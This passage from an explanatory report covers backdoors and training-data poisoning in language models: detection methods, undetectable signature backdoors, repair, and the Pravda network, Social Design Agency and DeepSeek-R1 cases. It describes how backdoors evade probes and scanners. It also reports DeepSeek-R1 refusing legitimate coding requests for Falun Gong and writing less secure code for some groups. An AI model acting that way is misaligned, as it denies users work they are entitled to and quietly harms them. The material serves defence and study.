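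Two outside attempts had less success with the scanner's approach. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested only the idea that models leak their triggers and left out the scanner's later steps. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an entry in the Jane Street contest, tried a modified version of the fragment search on the practice model and found nothing useful.

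Some backdoors have triggers other than a fixed phrase. *Lethe* (2025) describes some that need several separate words at once and others that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the assessor already knows the harmful behaviour and tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

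A search for triggers can also find one that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls such triggers natural trojans. TrojAI was a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body. Its researchers found that models often learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an adversary may be able to exploit these like planted triggers. The report calls reconstruction arguably the programme's most successful approach, but says that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's large language models because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be abstract.

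How much a scan reveals also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that one model in 1,000 on a public website has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 with backdoors and 999 without, so only 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Of the models that passed, about one in 8,200 would still have a backdoor. But if an adversary chose a kind of backdoor that the scanner cannot detect, a pass would be no evidence that the model is clean. An assessor can partly test for such blind spots by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and scanning it.

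### Examining activations

Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally while it processes an input. If a trigger changes them in a recognisable way, an assessor may be able to detect the trigger before the model produces a harmful output.

An early method of this kind, spectral signatures, needs the training data as well as the model. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry published it in 2018. For each label, the assessor records the activations *r*(*x*) for every training example *x*, calculates their average *r̄*, and finds the direction *v* in which they vary most. She then gives each example the score

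((*r*(*x*) − *r̄*) · *v*)²

Poisoned examples share a trigger, so they should lie far from the average in the same direction and have high scores. She removes the highest-scoring examples and trains the model again. This assumes that the poisoned examples are numerous and distinctive enough to determine *v*. A few hundred documents among hundreds of millions probably would not determine it, and pretraining text has no labels to group it by.

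A linear probe is a simpler test that computes a score as a fixed weighted sum of the model's activations. Matsuoka cites work in which probes detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an area under the curve (AUC) above 99 per cent. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Some of these probes needed no knowledge of the trigger. Matsuoka warns that the result may not hold for another family of models, or for a backdoor that an adversary trained to evade a known probe. When the Jane Street contestants tried a similar probe, strange but harmless text scored about as high as real triggers.

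A probe can miss a backdoor if it measures the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. Probes trained to recognise languages still classified the text as English through most of the later layers, because the signal to switch travelled in a form the probes did not measure.

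Attention heads are the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. In the same family of models, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. About three to six heads were in both groups, depending on the model's size. An assessor who looks for a separate mechanism may therefore miss a backdoor that mostly uses the model's normal ones.

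A reliable way to detect a backdoor may not show how to stop the behaviour it triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components called features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but changing them did not necessarily control the output. Removing certain other features did suppress the language switch.

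If a probe flags nothing, the assessor knows only that it found no warning sign in the inputs she tested, which may not have included the trigger. Probes are therefore more useful for checking inputs while a model is in use. Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem there, since at a rate of 1 per cent, a million harmless requests a day would produce 10,000 false alarms.

### Comparing models

An assessor who has a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored can train a program to tell them apart by their parameters. The program learns which patterns are typical of backdoors from statistics such as the average and spread of the parameters in each layer. It does not need to run the suspect model, so the assessor does not need to know the trigger.

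Reese and colleagues report that one such program had an AUC of 0.99 in two of TrojAI's three rounds on malware detectors and 0.72 in the third. Its AUC was 0.95 on language-processing models and 0.75 on models that locate objects in images. Detection became harder as models grew, because a large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes. The method also assumes that the reference models resemble the suspect one. Nobody has a large collection of frontier language models with known backdoors, so a clean result on a model of that size would be weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

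Comparing a fine-tuned model with the version it came from needs only one reference model. The Jane Street contestants did this with the practice model, whose original version was public. They exaggerated the differences between the two sets of parameters, and the altered model began to write out the golden ratio, which was the hidden behaviour. They then searched for inputs that produced this output and found several related to pi. The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi.

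On the large models, the same team found different hidden behaviours and triggers, and checked them carefully. They could not get comparable results when they looked for one model's supposed behaviour in another, or find reliable triggers for these outputs in the original model. Yet their answer for the first large model had nothing to do with the Game of Life. Their checks suggest that the fine-tuning had affected these outputs, but that was not enough to identify the backdoor. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another contestant's account, also reports more progress from working with the parameters than from prompts and activations.

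If the original model already had the backdoor, this comparison may not reveal it. An assessor with enough resources can instead train two models on data from different sources and examine the prompts that they answer differently. Poison from a single source should affect only one of the models. She still has to find a prompt that contains the trigger, unless she keeps both models in use and compares their answers to every request.

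### What a developer can prove

A developer who uses many models in this way can prove that a limited amount of poison would not change a particular answer. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi showed how in 2021 with a method called Deep Partition Aggregation. Li and colleagues list it among the defences that developers apply during training.

The developer divides the training samples into, say, 1,000 groups. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a group based only on its content, so adding a sample does not move any of the others. She trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every input. An inserted sample enters only one group, so it can change only one model's vote.

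Suppose that 700 models classify a sign as "stop" and 300 as "speed limit". Each inserted sample can at most move one vote from one side to the other. After *m* changes, "stop" still has at least 700 − *m* votes and "speed limit" has at most 300 + *m*, so "stop" wins if

700 − *m* > 300 + *m*

This is true for any *m* up to 199. With 200 changes, the vote could be a tie. The proof holds whatever the samples contain, so it also applies to backdoors and to sign pictures with a trigger on them. It shows that up to 199 inserted samples cannot have changed the answer, but not that the answer is correct.

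The developer has to store and run 1,000 models. Each one learns from only a thousandth of the data, so it is likely to be less accurate than a single model trained on everything. The method suits a classifier with a simple task and few possible answers, because a small share of the data may be enough to learn the task and the votes are easy to count.

Splitting the training data among many models and having them vote suits large language models much less well. If a developer divided 11 trillion tokens among 1,000 models, each would get 11 billion, slightly less than the 600-million-parameter models were trained on in the 250-document experiment. Models of that size cannot match a frontier model. They would also give 1,000 differently worded answers to an open question, with no obvious way to count votes. The developer could have them vote on each token, but one changed token could alter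 everything after it, so the guarantee would have to hold at every step.

The guarantee is also conservative, because its proof assumes that a single sample can completely control a model. If an adversary's 250 documents were spread at random over 1,000 groups, most models would receive none and few would receive more than one, which is probably too little to plant a backdoor in any of them. However, the guarantee gives no protection against someone who can insert thousands of samples.

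### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed that an adversary who trains a model can give it a backdoor that no practical test can find. The backdoor uses digital signatures, the same technique that lets a curator prove she approved a list of files. It activates only when the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the adversary's secret key. An assessor who only sends inputs therefore cannot find one that exposes the backdoor unless she can break the signature scheme. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some simple kinds of model, inspecting the parameters does not help.

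This result depends on the adversary controlling the training, like the dishonest cloud company in the road-sign experiment. Someone who can only add documents to the data cannot choose exactly how the model detects the trigger. Backdoors learned from data also tend to be less precise. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An assessor has more chances to find an imprecise backdoor, although an adversary might make it more precise with further training.

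The result means that a buyer who has reason to distrust a model's developer cannot rely on tests to clear the model, however many she runs. She needs evidence of how the developer trained it, or a model from someone else. The result does not show that poisoned training data are undetectable.

### Removing a backdoor and checking the repair

A developer who finds a backdoor can train the model further, alter the parts of the model that produce the behaviour, or remove the poisoned data and train again. Further training is usually the cheapest, but the earlier experiments showed that ordinary post-training can leave a backdoor in place. If she knows the trigger, she can train the model to respond normally when it appears, but the model may learn to ignore only the phrases she used. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an experiment in which adversarial training, where developers try to provoke bad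 behaviour and then correct it, made backdoors harder to detect.

Researchers are also working on ways to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. One method disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. Matsuoka reports that this improved removal in the models tested. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) starts from the idea that different backdoors share internal mechanisms, so a defender might remove an unknown backdoor by planting her own and then removing it.

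TrojAI measured repairs by a score called fidelity. If *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the backdoor's success rates before and after the repair, and *M*₀ and *M*₁ are the model's scores on a general test, then

fidelity = ((*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀) × (*M*₁ / *M*₀)

If a repair reduces the backdoor's success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and the test score from 60 to 57, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A perfect repair scores 1. The best entry scored 0.52 on a language-model leaderboard from late 2024 that Reese and colleagues reproduce. They conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still unsolved.

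A single fidelity score can hide whether a repair left some of the backdoor in place or damaged the model's ability. A repair that halves the backdoor's success rate and leaves the model's ability intact scores 0.5, and so does one that removes the backdoor completely but halves the model's test score. The developer should look at backdoor removal and retained ability separately, because she might accept a weaker model but not one whose backdoor still works half the time.

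The most dependable repair, if the developer can find all the poisoned samples, is to remove them and retrain from a version of the model that never trained on them. This is affordable if the poison was in a small fine-tuning dataset, but if it was in the pretraining data, the developer may have to repeat the most expensive part of the work. A hospital that fine-tuned somebody else's poisoned model cannot remove the backdoor by cleaning its own data.

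To check any of these repairs, she should first confirm that her test activates the backdoor in the unrepaired model. Otherwise, a clean result after the repair might only mean that the test does not work. She should then give the repaired model the original trigger, parts of it, similar phrases, and the trigger in different positions. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors, and that the trigger's position made little difference. After retraining, she can also compare the retrained model with one that was never trained on the suspect source. If only the retrained model responds to the trigger, she probably missed some of the poison.

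She also needs to run enough tests. If the trigger fails in all 300 tests, she can be 95 per cent confident that it works less than 1 per cent of the time. If an agent meets the trigger 32 times, a 1 per cent success rate would still give the adversary about a 27 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to 0.01 per cent, she would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

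## How to tell deliberate contamination from accident, and how to respond

A developer can repair a model without knowing how the bad samples got into its training data. But what she does next depends on whether somebody planted them, because an adversary may plant more after she removes the first set.

Deliberate and accidental contamination may look the same in the model. Suppose a coding assistant writes an insecure login check whenever a prompt mentions a certain software library. An adversary may have planted examples that teach this, or hundreds of websites may have copied the same careless tutorial. Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source*, a legal guide for Nigerian businesses, reserves "poisoning" for deliberate manipulation and calls other cases contamination, bias or a failure of data quality, because the investigation, legal analysis and remedy differ.

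Some bad data are deliberate but not aimed at a model. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, distinguishes between direct attempts to corrupt AI systems and false stories that those systems absorb because the stories have spread so widely. If a propagandist invents a story to deceive newspaper readers, and a crawler collects it and a model learns it, he has affected the model by accident. To call this training-data poisoning, an investigator needs evidence that the propagandist wanted to change a model.

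### Evidence of intent

A narrow trigger is the most distinctive sign of deliberate contamination. Careless tutorials make a model's code worse in many situations, while a planted backdoor may appear only in response to one odd phrase. However, models also learn narrow shortcuts that nobody planted, so the investigator should search the training data for the phrase. If the phrase occurs only in 250 documents that all teach the same fault, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it is the name of an old library whose manual contained a mistake, the manual probably explains the fault.

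It also helps to ask who benefits, especially when the fault serves one party in particular, for instance by sending data to a server that party controls. Otherwise the answer is less informative, because almost any fault benefits somebody. A flaw in a bank's software, for example, is useful to every thief who finds it.

Where and when the samples appeared can be evidence of coordination. Similar text on 200 unrelated websites in the week before a crawl suggests a plan. But a company's press release can also appear on 200 websites in a day, and a news event can prompt many people to write about the same thing at once.

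People who plant samples often hide what they are doing with false accounts, backdated pages or text that crawlers can read but visitors cannot see. Honest people also use pseudonyms, and web designers hide text for ordinary reasons, such as making menus that open on a click. Concealment is stronger evidence of deliberate contamination when its only use is to get past a reviewer.

The best evidence is usually a provenance record that leads to a person. Even then, the investigator has to check that the named person made the change, because somebody else may have used a stolen password. An adversary who expects an investigation can also leave clues that point to a rival.

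### How far the evidence should change an estimate

The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose that 1 per cent of faults like this one are deliberate, and that the evidence is 30 times likelier under sabotage than under accident. The investigator multiplies the odds of sabotage by 30:

(1 / 99) × 30 = 30 / 99

probability of sabotage = 30 / (30 + 99) ≈ 23%

The result is lower than many people expect because accidents are much more common than deliberate contamination. Among 10,000 faults, 100 are deliberate and 9,900 are accidents. If the evidence appears in 60 per cent of the deliberate cases and 2 per cent of the accidents, it appears in 60 deliberate cases and 198 accidents. Deliberate cases then make up 60 of the 258 faults that show the evidence, or 23 per cent.

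A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 90 per cent, if it was independent of the first. The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Share of such faults that are deliberate | After one piece of evidence | After two independent pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 47% |
| 1% | 23% | 90% |
| 10% | 77% | 99% |

Investigators can easily mistake related clues for independent ones. One press release would produce both identical wording on many sites and publication on the same day, so an investigator who multiplied by 30 for each clue would count the same fact twice.

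Nobody has a reliable count of how many such faults are deliberate, so an investigator has to judge the starting probability of sabotage. She should state her figure and show how the result changes with other figures. In the example, the missing evidence lowers the probability from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but a saboteur who knows what investigators look for will leave less evidence, so finding none should then lower the probability by less.

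### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material, and researchers have accused it of trying to influence AI systems. Axios described it as having about 150 sites in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) count 3.6 million of its articles from 2024 in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard.

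The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", meaning the mass production of false stories to manipulate the output of large language models. Its *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* explains that the sites were so hard for people to use that the group thought their main purpose was to spread text automatically. The group's researchers were cautious about motive, writing of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab is more confident, and its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) says the network is "almost certainly" meant to shape the answers of certain models.

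Sites that nobody reads are good evidence of a machine audience, but the machines could be search engines, since people built websites to climb search rankings long before chatbots existed. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that propagandists had thought of the idea, but it is weaker evidence of what the network's operators intended.

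NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims that the network had spread. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, the chatbots repeated the claims 33.55 per cent of the time, debunked them 48.22 per cent of the time and gave no real answer the rest of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticise the audit for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for not publishing all the questions or the rules for sorting the answers. They also say it counted a claim as repeated even when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard does list debunked claims separately, but outsiders can't check its figures without the sorting rules.

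In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two countries, which produced 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Of the 34 answers that cited one, 14 were to NewsGuard's questions and 20 were to questions written to match details found only in Pravda's stories. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had reached a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little, and used whatever they could find.

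This explains well how the claims reached the answers, but it is weak evidence of what the network's operators wanted. Someone trying to influence a chatbot would succeed first on obscure subjects, where few accurate pages compete with theirs, though Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions. Citations concentrated on obscure subjects are therefore about as likely whether or not the operators meant to influence chatbots, and should hardly change the estimate of intent. Alyukov and colleagues themselves note that somebody can create a data void on purpose.

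Later audits show how much the result depends on the questions. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Of the 128 answers from each model, 70 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's and 71 per cent of Mistral Large's repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. By contrast, Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports a test by the German broadcaster NDR in which chatbots cited the network in only 2 of 30 queries.

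In the largest of these audits, *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4 per cent in Latvian. But the Pravda network supplied only 1 per cent of these citations, and most of the rest came from openly Russian state media and institutions. A coordinated campaign might have made the citations more common before the vote, but they did not increase. They appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't fully explain them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute them mainly to the way assistants select sources.

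The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplied several rough estimates to get this figure, so an error in any of them affects the total. One of them, the share of news-related chatbot use that concerns Ukraine, is based on Google searches.

Most of this evidence concerns pages that a chatbot finds while answering a question. To check whether the network's text could also have entered training data, DFRLab searched Common Crawl. It found 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A single crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if one crawl held all 40,000, they would make up only 0.002 per cent of it.

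A page archived by Common Crawl may never reach a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model without post-training, the first sentence of an article to see whether it would produce the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation's site, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab could not run a useful test on the Pravda network, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

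DFRLab cites the 250-document experiment as a reason for alarm, but the network's claims have no rare trigger and, like false vaccine advice, have to compete with accurate pages. The RT article shows that a model can memorise propaganda. But RT also writes for human readers, so memorisation alone doesn't show whether RT meant to train a model.

The clearest evidence of intent concerns a different organisation, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions for spreading Kremlin disinformation. Baker and Bengani (2026) describe 73 leaked files from the agency in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*. One plan, for Germany, was to "train" six AI platforms a month on edited articles. A proposal for a copy of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia included hosting it in Turkey to hide the Russian connection. European officials and researchers believed the files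 were genuine, and Baker and Bengani used internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in them existed.

These files contain a stated aim, a party that would benefit, a schedule and a plan to conceal the source, which is far more than anyone has published about the Pravda network. They do not show that the plan worked. "Train" may also have meant getting pages into the search results that chatbots read.

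### Artists and activists

Some people who contaminate training data say so openly. Segre's *Envenenar la IA* describes Nightshade, a program that researchers in Chicago introduced in 2023. It alters pictures in ways people cannot see but that can make a model trained on them mistake a dog for a cat. Artists use it to protect work they publish online from developers who would train on it without permission. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who go further and encourage people to flood the internet with misleading text to make future models less useful.

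Both groups act adversarially, because they want a model to behave in ways its developer does not. It is harder to say whether they are malicious. An activist who wants all chatbots to become unreliable needs the damage, even if he regards it as a public service, whereas an artist who would be content if developers left her pictures alone does not need any model to fail. The textbook's definition of a threat covers both, because it includes the words "malicious or adversarial". An assessor who looked only for malice could overlook people with a sincere grievance and the ability to alter training data.

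The two also expose different people to harm. An altered picture affects only models trained on it, and a developer can avoid the damage by asking permission. False medical advice posted in protest could harm people who had no part in the dispute, such as a patient who reads it or a hospital whose supplier trained on it. TechRadar warns that specialised systems in hospitals and banks may be easier to damage than a large commercial chatbot, because they often use narrower datasets and fewer security checks. Segre reports a legal debate about whether such "preventive sabotage" is legitimate, and whether the people responsible could be liable if an altered model harms somebody else.

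The motive affects which remedy might work. The developer could reach an agreement with artists by paying them or leaving out their work, but this would not satisfy an activist who objects to AI itself. A criminal might also use the same tools while claiming to protest.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), the security company CrowdStrike reported a pattern that resembles a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and added unrelated phrases, such as a statement that the code was for a company in Taiwan. With 121 combinations of phrases and five attempts at each task, it sent 30,250 prompts to each model it tested.

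DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt had no added phrase. When the prompt specified that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or 8.2 percentage points. About 68 of the 250 answers to the Tibet prompt were vulnerable, compared with about 48 expected at the ordinary rate.

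Phrases about Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code. A few of the 121 combinations would stand out by chance, but those would be unlikely to involve such closely related subjects. Another AI model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and agreed with a human on 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers. Its mistakes would make the rates less exact, but would create the pattern only if they were more common for these subjects.

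In a second test, the experimenters asked the model for a website for a Uyghur group. It built a working site but left the administrator's page open to anyone. The same request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws. The model also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its written reasoning.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese political rules, and that the model learned to associate the groups' names with bad things in general. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, in which training on one behaviour unexpectedly makes a model behave badly elsewhere. If so, the refusals could be a direct result of the political training, and the insecure code an accidental side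 effect.

The size of the effect supports CrowdStrike's view. A backdoor that raises the rate of flaws from 19 to 27 per cent would be little use to an attacker who needs a particular flaw in a particular program, whereas the road-sign backdoors worked more than 90 per cent of the time. The Chinese government's hostility to these groups is a possible motive, but it would also explain the political training. No one has published poisoned samples or an instruction to produce the flaws. In either case, users should test the model on their own tasks. DeepSeek is best placed to find the cause because it has the training data and can train versions without the political material.

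### Whether anyone has poisoned a deployed model

A limited search of news coverage from 2025 and 2026 found no confirmed case of an adversary planting a backdoor in a deployed model through its training data. Articles about the danger, such as ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, cite laboratory experiments. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since a company that found a backdoor might not announce it. An investigator should therefore start with a low probability of sabotage, but not zero, because no evidence could then raise it.

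### How to respond

A developer should contain the fault, preserve the evidence, find the affected versions, roll back or retrain, and disclose what happened. She can begin all of these steps before she knows whether the fault was deliberate, because customers need protection from careless contamination as well as from poisoning.

To contain the fault, she can withdraw the model, send users to an earlier version, or remove an agent's permission to run commands. She should also stop any training run that uses the suspect source. Blocking a known trigger may help for a few hours, but similar phrases can activate the same backdoor. If a chatbot is only finding false pages on the web, she can block the sites that publish them, but this won't work for long against a network that keeps adding new sites, as NewsGuard says the Pravda network does.

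The developer should start preserving evidence at the same time, because a hurried engineer may delete the suspect files to make the problem go away. She should keep the model's parameters, the training data, the filters she used, the access logs, and the prompts and answers that revealed the fault. She should also save dated copies of suspect web pages, since their owners can change them. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) explains that ordinary security logs are often not enough, because somebody may have poisoned the data weeks or months before anyone notices, and the model's answers may shift in ways that are hard to distinguish from normal variation.

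A hospital that uses a supplier's model will not have most of these records. Legal 500 warns that the contract may not cover help with an investigation, so the hospital needs to negotiate a right to that help before anything goes wrong.

The developer finds the affected versions by tracing the suspect samples to every model that trained on them. Suppose she released versions in January, March and May, and a supplier's files arrived in February. If the fault appears in March and May but not in January, the files are a plausible cause, but anything else she added in February could also be responsible. She must also check models that trained on the faulty model's output. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed more extreme versions of the same biases.

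The developer can then return to a version trained before the suspect data arrived, or remove the data and retrain. An older version may have faults she has since fixed, so she needs to test it before relying on it. If she has published the model's parameters, she cannot recall the copies and can only warn the people who downloaded them.

Disclosure to customers should cover which versions are affected, what the model does wrong and what they should do. Publishing the exact trigger would help customers check their records, but would also give it to strangers who might use it. She can first share it privately with customers who can act on it, and publish it after they stop using the affected versions. If she does not know the cause, she should say so.

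The possibility of sabotage can justify extra precautions long before anyone has proved it. Suppose searching everything else a suspect supplier has provided would cost 10, and would prevent a loss of 100 if the supplier was a saboteur. The search is worthwhile if the probability of sabotage is above 10 per cent, so the 23 per cent in the earlier illustration is enough. But 23 per cent is far too low for a public accusation, which would have a 77 per cent chance of blaming somebody for sabotage that never happened.

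Punishing someone requires much stronger evidence of who acted and what they intended. For most computer crimes, a prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant acted knowingly or on purpose. A customer suing a careless developer over a faulty model may not have to prove that anyone meant harm. Governments can impose sanctions without a criminal trial, but they still have to decide who was responsible.

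Sanctions may have made the Social Design Agency's work more expensive, but they did not persuade it to stop. The United States sanctioned the agency in March 2024, according to *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, and the European Union and Britain have done the same. Yet the leaked files run to April 2026 and include new plans to influence AI systems. Punishment deters only people who expect it to reach them and who would lose more from it than they hope to gain. When an attacker is in a country that protects him, a developer has to rely mainly on making the attack fail.
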